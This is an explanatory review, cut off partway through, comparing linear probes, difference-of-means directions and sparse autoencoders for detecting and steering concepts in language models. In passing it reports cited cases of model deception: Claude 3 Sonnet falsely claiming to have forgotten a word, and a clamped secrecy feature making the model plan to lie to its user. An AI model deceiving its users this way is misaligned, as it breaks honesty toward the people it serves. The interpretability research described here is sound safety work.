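# When simple linear methods match or beat sparse autoencoders on AI safety tasks

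## Linear methods and sparse autoencoders explained

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and uses the result to pick its next word. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model by recording the intermediate numbers and sometimes changing them. This matters for AI safety because these numbers can contain evidence of the truth even when the model writes something false, and researchers may be able to use them to detect a dangerous request before the model answers it.

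Most of this work uses either linear methods or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A linear method is used to find a single concept that the researcher has chosen beforehand, such as dishonesty, and needs a modest number of example texts with and without it. An SAE is a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands or millions of components, without a predefined list of concepts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, put substantial resources into SAEs in 2023 and 2024. When researchers began to compare the two on practical tasks in 2025, linear methods, which need less compute, often did as well as SAEs or better, but not on every task.

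### Activations and directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this stream as the direct path from the model's input to its output, a running value that each layer reads and adds to. In the small model Pythia-70M, each activation has 512 entries; larger models use several thousand.

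An activation reflects only its own token and the ones before it. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal" have the same activation at "bar", because the words that show whether it means a pub or a rod come later. The choice of which token's activation to read therefore matters a good deal.

The obvious way to read an activation is one entry at a time, and it works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have mostly settled on a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may run across all the entries at once. A direction is itself a vector $w$, and the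 amount of the concept in an activation $h$ is the weighted sum

$$\text{score}(h) = h \cdot w = \sum_i h_i w_i .$$

A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains it, is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts interfere a little, but the arrangement can still work as long as only a few are present at once.

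### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest method starts from a contrast set, two groups of texts that differ in the concept of interest. Run the model on both, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$w_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h .$$

This method is called the difference of means. For example, if each activation has two numbers, honest answers might give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and dishonest ones (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, −1). An activation's score is its dot product with this direction. A new activation (4, 2) scores 10, which is above the score of 6 at the midpoint between the two averages, so the method classifies the new answer as honest.

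A linear probe has the same form but gets its weights by fitting. In the usual version, logistic regression, the probe turns its score into a probability,

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h \cdot w + b)}},$$

and an optimiser adjusts $w$ and the offset $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes such probes as statistics-based, because they aim only at getting the labels right, and classes the difference of means as geometry-oriented, because it starts from an assumption about how the two groups lie in space.

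*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that logistic regression and difference of means can find different directions even on clean data. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and the statements also vary in an unrelated way, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to truth. Topic then adds noise to any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression fits the labels better by tilting its weights until topic cancels out, but the tilted direction no longer points along truth. Difference of means avoids this because topics are equally common among true and false statements, so they drop out when one average is subtracted from the other. The tilt may be harmless or even useful for a detector, but it is more of a concern for someone who wants to steer the model along the direction and observe the effect. Both methods are vulnerable to an unbalanced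 contrast set. If the false statements are also longer, for example, the direction will partly reflect length.

Labels need not cost much. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, used 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model wrote the positive examples at less than $0.00006 each, so a concept's whole set costs under a cent, and fitting a direction to it takes little computing. The harder part is knowing which concept to look for and producing genuine examples of it. Examples that mention baseball are easy to produce, but producing examples of a model deceiving its user is itself a research problem.

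### Principal components of contrasts

A third linear method is designed to need almost no labels. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call it linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. They put each text into a template that draws attention to the concept, for example by asking the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, and record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour like honesty, they instead run the same statement twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest one.

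They then sort the activations into pairs, typically between 5 and 128 of them, and take the difference within each pair, scaled to length one:

$$\delta = \frac{h_i - h_j}{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert}.$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This direction, the first principal component, is the "reading vector". A new text's score is the dot product of its activation and the reading vector, after normalisation.

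For honest and dishonest pairs, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference before running PCA, because PCA ordinarily begins by subtracting the average. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, the concept would be mostly in that average, and subtracting the average would remove it. With alternating signs, the average is near zero and the concept shows up as variation.

Texts can also be paired at random, which Zou and colleagues report often works well enough. Researchers still need a few labelled examples to tell which end of a principal component means "true", because its sign is arbitrary. Zou and colleagues also used some labelled examples to choose the layer. The bigger risk is that LAT finds whatever varies most between the paired texts, which is the intended concept only if the texts are chosen carefully.

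### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes in an activation $h$ with $n$ entries and tries to give the same activation back, by way of a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, slightly adapted, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

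Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its value is its activation strength, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. So the decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and $S(z)$ penalises the use of many latents. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two.

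Versions differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalised the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty). This penalty is easy to optimise, but it also pushes the strengths of active latents below their proper values. To address this, later TopK SAEs keep the K largest entries and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the kind in Gemma Scope, instead give each latent its own threshold, leave values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

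Jørgensen and Hansen prefer to think of an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, which is probably the most helpful picture for comparing SAEs with linear methods. Like a probe, each row of the encoder computes a weighted sum and applies a cut-off, but it is trained without labels that specify what to detect.

Training SAEs can take far more computing and storage than training a probe. Gemma Scope covers the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and used over a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on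 an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. A probe on the raw activations can use any information in that remainder, but a method that uses only the latents cannot. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never fired across a sample of ten million tokens.

The latents have no labels after training. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns (2025)* distinguishes a feature, which is a number the SAE computes, from a concept, which people can put into words. A feature is interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept, but the loss function does not require this. To work out what a latent represents, people look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or change its value and watch the output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language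 Models* (2026) lists these two methods.

Millions of latents are too many to describe by hand, so the work has to be automated. Cunningham and colleagues gave a language model samples of text on which a latent fired, had it write a description, and then had it use the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other text. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the one described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means the description was useless for predicting when the latent would fire.

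Jørgensen and Hansen instead use labelled data to name latents, matching the texts on which a latent fires to the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts. This can give better names, but it also means that using the SAE for a particular purpose requires labels, even though training it did not.

### Detection, steering and auditing

Comparisons between these methods concern three jobs, and an SAE latent plays a somewhat different part in each.

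Detection means deciding whether a text contains a known concept, such as a request for help with a weapon. Any of the linear directions can do this with its score. The most direct SAE counterpart uses the strength of one latent as the score. A researcher can choose the latent by its description. Wu and colleagues also tried running every latent over the labelled training examples and keeping the one that best separated those with the concept from those without it.

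A single latent may be too narrow, so many studies use a k-sparse probe, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) defines as a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues worked with neurons. They kept only those whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then refit a logistic regression on the $k$ they selected. The same method can be applied to latents. Its appeal is that a person can see which few named latents the classifier depends on, though this advantage fades as $k$ grows.

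Steering changes the model's behaviour while it generates text. The basic method adds a multiple of a direction $w$ to the activation $h$ at each token, giving $h' = h + \alpha w$. Zou and colleagues also describe removing a concept by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along $w$. With an SAE, researchers normally use the latent's decoder direction as $w$, because the encoder's weights are suited to detection and may include terms that only cancel noise.

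Templeton and colleagues steered by "clamping": compute the latents, set latent $j$ to a fixed value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. This sounds more elaborate than it is. Write out the algebra and everything cancels except

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. Clamping is ordinary addition along one direction, with the amount adjusted token by token. When a difference of means and an SAE latent compete at steering, then, the contest is mostly about which of them has found the better vector.

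Auditing differs from the other tasks because the auditor does not know in advance what is wrong with the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* illustrates this with a case study in which researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. Its architecture does not allow this, but it replied that it had forgotten the word. Among the latents active just before the answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum value, the response changed to one that revealed the word and acknowledged that the model could not forget it. The researchers had not set out to look for internal conflict, and they would have had to think of it first to train a linear probe for it. Linear methods are still an option for an auditor who already suspects specific problems, since the auditor can build a contrast set for each one.

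### Scoring a detector

Most detection studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 2.5 and 1. Matching each harmful request with each harmless one makes four pairs. The harmful request scores higher in every pair except 2 and 2.5, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

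Because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks examples, it requires no threshold and works for comparing methods whose scores have quite different scales. For the same reason, it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the rest raises 585 alarms, 495 of them false. AUROC on a balanced test set doesn't reflect how many alarms would be false, so some studies also report results at a fixed, low rate of false alarms.

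The methods score tokens, but the label usually belongs to a whole text, so the token scores have to be combined, or pooled. Readers of these comparisons easily overlook the choice of pooling method. Suppose the four tokens of one text score 0.1, 0.2, 4 and 0.1, and those of another score 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Taking the maximum ranks the first text higher (4 against 1.5), while taking the mean ranks the second higher (1.25 against 1.1). The maximum suits a concept that appears in one word, and the mean suits one spread through the text. Some detectors use a weighted average and learn the weights from the data. For a plain linear score, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations first and scoring the average. For an SAE latent, the order matters because a latent that is active on only a few tokens can fall below its cut-off when the activations are averaged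 first. Two studies with the same model and data may therefore get different results only because they pooled differently.

The hardest condition is distribution shift, where the test data differ in kind from the training data. A detector may have learned something that only happened to occur with the concept in its training examples, and testing it on similar examples will not reveal this. Zou and colleagues derived a truthfulness direction from science exam questions and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Wu and colleagues added texts that use a word related to the concept, but in the wrong sense, only to their test set. Safety work can hardly avoid distribution shift, because nobody yet has examples of the lies and attacks that matter most.

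### The case for sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024

Linear probes were already familiar when the first SAE results on language models appeared in autumn 2023. SAEs still attracted enthusiasm, partly for the scientific reason that if superposition made neurons hard to interpret, SAEs might undo it. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and found latents that each responded to one recognisable thing. They listed what a good decomposition would allow, including monitoring when a specific feature activates and changing the network's behaviour in predictable ways.

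Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues showed that this also worked on a model of commercial size, Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been an open question. They reported latents for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, and biological weapons. Clamping the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation made the model plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also gives the clearest argument for training an SAE despite the extra effort. The SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, after which a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find the relevant one, whereas a probe may need a new dataset for each concept. An SAE may also find concepts that nobody would have thought to label, while a probe depends on its designer's assumption about what the concept is. The paper's example is a model trained on moves in the board game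 Othello. Researchers first probed it for black and white pieces, but it turned out to represent the board in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

Lieberum and colleagues hoped sparse autoencoders could help fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. Templeton and colleagues hoped for a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so once deployed. They were somewhat encouraged that their latents, learned from text alone, also responded to images of the same things.

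Their paper states that none of its results establish that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, and that finding the rest with the same method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. Investment in SAEs continued after this. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority that same year.

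## What theory and synthetic data predict

When researchers know which concept they want and have enough labelled examples of it, simple theory favours a direction fitted to those labels over anything an SAE learns without them. The theory also predicts that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. An example with only two coordinates shows both effects. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so for questions that such an example cannot settle, researchers use synthetic activations built from concepts they choose.

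### The best detector for a known concept

Suppose the activations with a concept form one Gaussian cloud and those without it form another, and the clouds have the same shape but different centres. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together. Now draw one activation at random from each cloud and score both with weights $w$. The gap between the two scores follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $w \cdot \delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

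$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The weights that make it as large as possible are

$$w^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Medical statisticians use the same result to combine several biomarkers into one diagnostic score. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives Su and Liu's version, which also covers two classes with different covariance matrices by replacing $\Sigma$ with the sum of the two matrices.

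Now suppose the activations have two coordinates, and the concept raises the mean of the first by 1 without changing the mean of the second. Each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The difference of means, (1, 0), uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of about 0.76. The optimal direction is proportional to (1, −0.9) and has an AUROC of about 0.95.

The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it helps because it contains a nearly complete copy of the noise in the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the class averages at 1.

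For clouds of this kind, no detector does better than the optimal linear one. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a weighted sum with a cutoff, so it can at best match the probe. It does so only if its encoder weights point in the same direction as the probe's, which nothing in SAE training encourages.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a probe has to estimate their covariances from data. Several thousand coordinates have millions of covariances, far too many to estimate accurately from a few hundred examples. Practitioners therefore penalise large weights, and as the penalty grows, the fitted direction moves towards the difference of means. On a small dataset, the probe and the difference of means may give quite similar directions.

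### Why a better detector can steer worse

Suppose a researcher now adds each direction to the model's activations. Adding (1, 0) changes an activation exactly as the concept does. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second coordinate by 0.9, which the concept never does. If an activation starts at the centre of the cloud without the concept, this second edit moves it further from the centre of the cloud with the concept than about 88% of that cloud's own members, after allowing for the cloud's shape. Yet the probe's score rises by 1.81 with this edit and by only 1 with (1, 0), so a researcher who checked the steering with the same probe would think (1, −0.9) had worked better.

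Neuroscientists ran into this problem first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the data. In one of their examples, one recording channel picks up the brain signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights 1 and −1. A surgeon who read those weights as a map of the brain signal might cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$:

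$$a \propto \Sigma_x w ,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data together. Applied to (1, −0.9) in the example above, it returns a multiple of (1, 0), the difference of means.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) checked this on image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They added concepts artificially, for example by putting a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could compare the same image with and without the concept and learn its true direction. Difference of means was closer to that direction than the classifier weights were at all 13 convolutional layers of one network on all three controlled datasets, although the classifier weights separated the images better.

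In language models, the directions that detect a concept can differ greatly from those that steer it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares probes that detect when a text involves a particular value with contrast directions that make Llama 3.1 8B emphasise it. Across layers 8 to 28, the average absolute cosine between them was 0.025 to 0.037, so they were almost at right angles. Noise cancelling may not explain the whole difference, because the contrast directions came from activations recorded while the model generated text emphasising a value, and the probes had a different task.

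A 2023 EleutherAI post by Belrose makes a separate argument for difference of means that allows some labels to be wrong, as when labels for truth include human misconceptions. Suppose the model reads the concept through an unknown linear score $\beta \cdot h + \alpha$. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the labels better than a constant guess would. For the usual loss functions, this implies $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$, so adding the difference of means $\delta$ always moves the score the right way. Any other direction has a component at right angles to $\delta$, and $\beta$ could point against that component strongly enough to move the score the wrong way. Difference of means therefore has the best worst case. A later EleutherAI post proves a similar result for erasing a concept.

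In the two-coordinate example, adding the probe direction can steer the model backwards, even though it is the better detector. Suppose the model's own weights are $\beta = (1, 2)$, which detect the concept with an AUROC of about 0.6. Adding (1, 0) raises the model's score by 1, while adding the probe direction, (1, −0.9), changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, not its size. It also relies on the substantial assumption that the model's behaviour depends on a readout related to the labels. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a case where this assumption seems to fail. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, and a probe separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Their refusal direction, taken from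 the output weights for words such as "cannot", had a cosine of −0.06 with the difference of means. An SAE latent fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. In this model, registering that a name is unfamiliar and declining to answer appear to be largely separate processes.

A concept may also have no single steering direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, searched a model's written reasoning for activations that would produce the right answer when copied into a prompt asking only for the answer. Probes distinguished these activations from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. Mehrafarin and Konstas built steering directions from averages because the probe weights did not point along the difference between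 the classes. A separate direction for each question, built with knowledge of the correct answer, raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Averaging the directions over a task brought accuracy back to 46%.

Belrose's post does not explain why difference of means often still performs well as a detector under distribution shift. The example suggests that this may be because the probe relies on cancelling noise, which works only while the noise keeps the same structure. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to 0 in the test data, the probe's AUROC would drop from 0.95 to about 0.70, while difference of means would stay at 0.76. Shifts in real activations may not look like this, and a probe trained on more varied data would be less affected.

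### What a sparse autoencoder can lose

An SAE latent may be a badly aimed direction, but an SAE also discards part of the activation, and its training objective is a poor guide to whether the discarded part matters. In the two-coordinate example, the coordinates mostly vary together, along (1, 1). A reconstruction that kept only this direction would preserve 95% of the variance within each class, but the best possible AUROC would be about 0.64. The evidence for the concept is in the small difference between the coordinates, and discarding that difference adds little to the squared error.

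The errors of real SAEs have structure too. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its norm, with a linear function of the original activation. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so switching to a larger one may not recover the information a particular detector needs.

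Even when the SAE keeps the information, it may spread it across multiple latents. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, separate latents for firearms, explosives and other weapons might replace a single weapons latent. A k-sparse probe can combine the narrower latents if $k$ is large enough, but a detector that uses only one will miss most of what the original latent covered.

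Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found SAE latents that seemed to track the first letter of a word but failed to fire on particular words that began with it. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features, one of which could occur only when another did, as "dog" implies "animal". In that analogy, the SAE learned an "animal" latent that did not fire for dogs and a "dog" latent whose direction also included "animal".

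This arrangement reduces the sparsity penalty. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one and an activation contains both at strength 1, separate latents need two active entries whose strengths add up to 2. A single latent along the combined direction reconstructs the activation just as accurately with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. So the SAE can lower its loss by keeping the general latent inactive when the specific concept is present.

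In a safety detector, absorption would produce a "weapons" latent that fails on nerve gas because a "nerve gas" latent already covers it. The texts that activate the "weapons" latent most strongly can all still be about weapons, so reading them won't reveal the failure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. To measure absorption, researchers need to know where the concept occurs, which they determine with supervised probes.

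The dictionary may also have no latent for the concept, as Templeton and colleagues expected for many concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. But an SAE's latents can still detect a concept that was missing from its training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an SAE trained without images of tench, a kind of fish, still had latents that picked out tench, with a lower but reasonable score.

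A last problem is that, at some tokens, a few coordinates of a language model's activations take enormous values, which can dominate the variance of the whole dataset. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction.

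The dominant direction also distorts the latents. A TopK SAE has no penalty on activation strength, so it can rebuild the direction from many different combinations of latents, and each training run finds a different one. In five of the models, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. This made the important latents far more repeatable and cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Large activations therefore explain why the reported scores of some SAEs overstate their quality, but they explain only a small part of what most SAEs fail to capture. The distortion is smaller in released SAEs such as Gemma Scope 2, where the error outside the dominant direction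 was about twice the reported error.

### Synthetic activations with known features

When an SAE does poorly on a real model, it may have failed to find the concept, or the concept may not be a direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the second possibility by generating activations from 16,384 synthetic features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature is a fixed direction, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, and each activation is the sum of the features present, about 34 on average. Some features are common, but most are rare. Many belong to hierarchies, some are correlated, and the features overlap slightly because there are more of them than dimensions.

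They trained several kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations and matched each latent to the true feature whose direction was closest. They then measured how well each latent's firing predicted the feature's presence, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true occurrences found) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size so that general concepts get their own latents. They reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression probes on the same activations. Letting more latents fire at once improved recall but hurt precision, and no setting gave both high precision and high recall. The Matryoshka SAEs were also relatively poor at reconstruction. The SAEs with the best reconstruction, a type that picks its latents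 one after another, had poor F1 scores because they used accidental overlap between features to lower their error without learning the features.

This comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage in some ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so the SAEs could not learn every feature, and squared error encourages an SAE with too few latents to mix several features in one latent. They chose this setup deliberately because they think SAEs for real models face the same shortage. They also counted any activation above zero as a firing, without tuning a threshold on labels. However, the scoring also favors SAEs in one way, since a feature that no latent matches does not count against them. The probe average covers the 4,096 most common features, which may not be the ones the latents matched. The nine-point gap is therefore a rough figure, but it is large for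 data designed to suit SAEs.

The deeper objection is that the probes were trained on labels and the SAEs were not. Whether that matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to detect a known concept will need labelled examples anyway, if only to check that the chosen latent works, and may as well use them to fit a probe. An auditor looking for unknown problems has no such labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about that task. Researchers can remove the SAE's disadvantage by using the labels to train the same classifier on the raw activations and on the SAE's latents, but so far this has not produced a clear win for SAEs on in-distribution tests.

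### Where linear readouts fail

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes also have a serious weakness. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, there may be no linear way to read the concepts back, even when each one is represented as a direction.

A small version of their setup shows how. Three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1. Two are active at a time. In the training data, concept 2 occurs with either concept 1 or concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never occur together. A probe for concept 1 can avoid interference from concept 2 by pointing at right angles to it, which makes its score proportional to $z_1 - z_3$. This works perfectly on the training pairs, but when concepts 1 and 3 occur together, concept 3 lowers the score. If strengths are uniformly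 distributed, a probe that learned to flag $z_1 > 0.5$ then catches only a quarter of the cases it should.

The activation still contains enough information to recover $z_1$, because each point in the plane is a positive mixture of only one pair of directions. Sparse coding can find that mixture by searching, for each new activation, for the few dictionary entries that best rebuild it. An SAE's encoder tries to reach the same answer in one step, using weights learned from the training data, and can fail on new combinations too.

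In larger simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested all these methods on combinations withheld from training. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When it had to learn the dictionary, it scored 0.92 against 0.83 for linear probes at up to 500 concepts, but fell behind them at larger scales. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the slower search hardly helped, because many directions in the SAE's dictionary were wrong.

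There is much less evidence from real models. On eight text classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, learned sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, a probe on raw activations 95.6%, and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These datasets do not test withheld combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes a sparse coding method that gives more consistent results between training runs, and finds that the method performs close to the best SAEs on 113 labelled tasks. So sparse coding looks competitive on ordinary data, but its predicted advantage on new combinations remains untested in language models.

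It is also unclear how severe the problem is at realistic sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts and 100 active at once, linear recovery would need about 20,000 dimensions and sparse coding about 920. A typical model has around 4,000. These figures come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so they are more illustrations than predictions. By the same formulas, linear recovery on SynthSAEBench would need about 2,000 dimensions. SynthSAEBench has only 768, yet probes trained on it do very well, at least on the kinds of combination they saw in training.

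The opposite worry is that probes succeed too easily. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained neural network. With about 100 units in the network, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, because a linear probe can read nearly any smooth function of the inputs from a wide enough set of random features.

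They propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the activations' variance the concept can predict. In the simulation, this share was about 0.2 for an untrained network with 1,024 units and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The second checks whether the concept lines up with the directions of greatest variance, and the third checks whether the probe still works in a different setting, such as a new visual style. Six pretrained vision models fell between the two simulated networks. The variance tests would be too strict for most safety concepts. Deception, for example, could be a real direction in a language model and still account for very little of its variance. Transfer to new settings is the more useful check. A detector can be valuable even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, but steering along that direction requires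 separate evidence that it affects behaviour.

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated concepts, but some neurons may be useful as they are. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues found a neuron that separated real names from invented ones with 88% accuracy, though it may have other functions too. If many neurons each have one main function, k-sparse probes on neurons could offer some of the readability of SAE latents without training a dictionary. Some of these neurons could still be poor detectors because they cover only part of a concept. It would also remain unclear how to interpret the residual stream, where contributions from many neurons add together and where most probes and SAEs are applied.

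## Benchmarks on labelled text

Two benchmarks published in early 2025 compared SAEs with simple methods on hundreds of concepts in real language models, and SAEs did worse in both. In each, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. In theory, SAEs should help least under these conditions, but their supporters had some reason to hope they would do better when the labels were few or unreliable.

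### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, started from the hope that SAE latents would help classifiers trained on poor data. If a handful of latents already correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier that weighs only those latents is less likely to overfit than one that fits thousands of weights to raw activations. With poor data, this advantage could outweigh the loss of the information that the SAE discards.

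They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Many have little to do with safety, such as those on whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether a medical text concerns lung cancer. In twenty-one, the label is whether the text contains a phrase such as "living room". Others are closer to safety work, including sets on toxic comments, hate speech, popular misconceptions and moral judgements. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

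The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token of each text. The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Each method had ten candidate settings.

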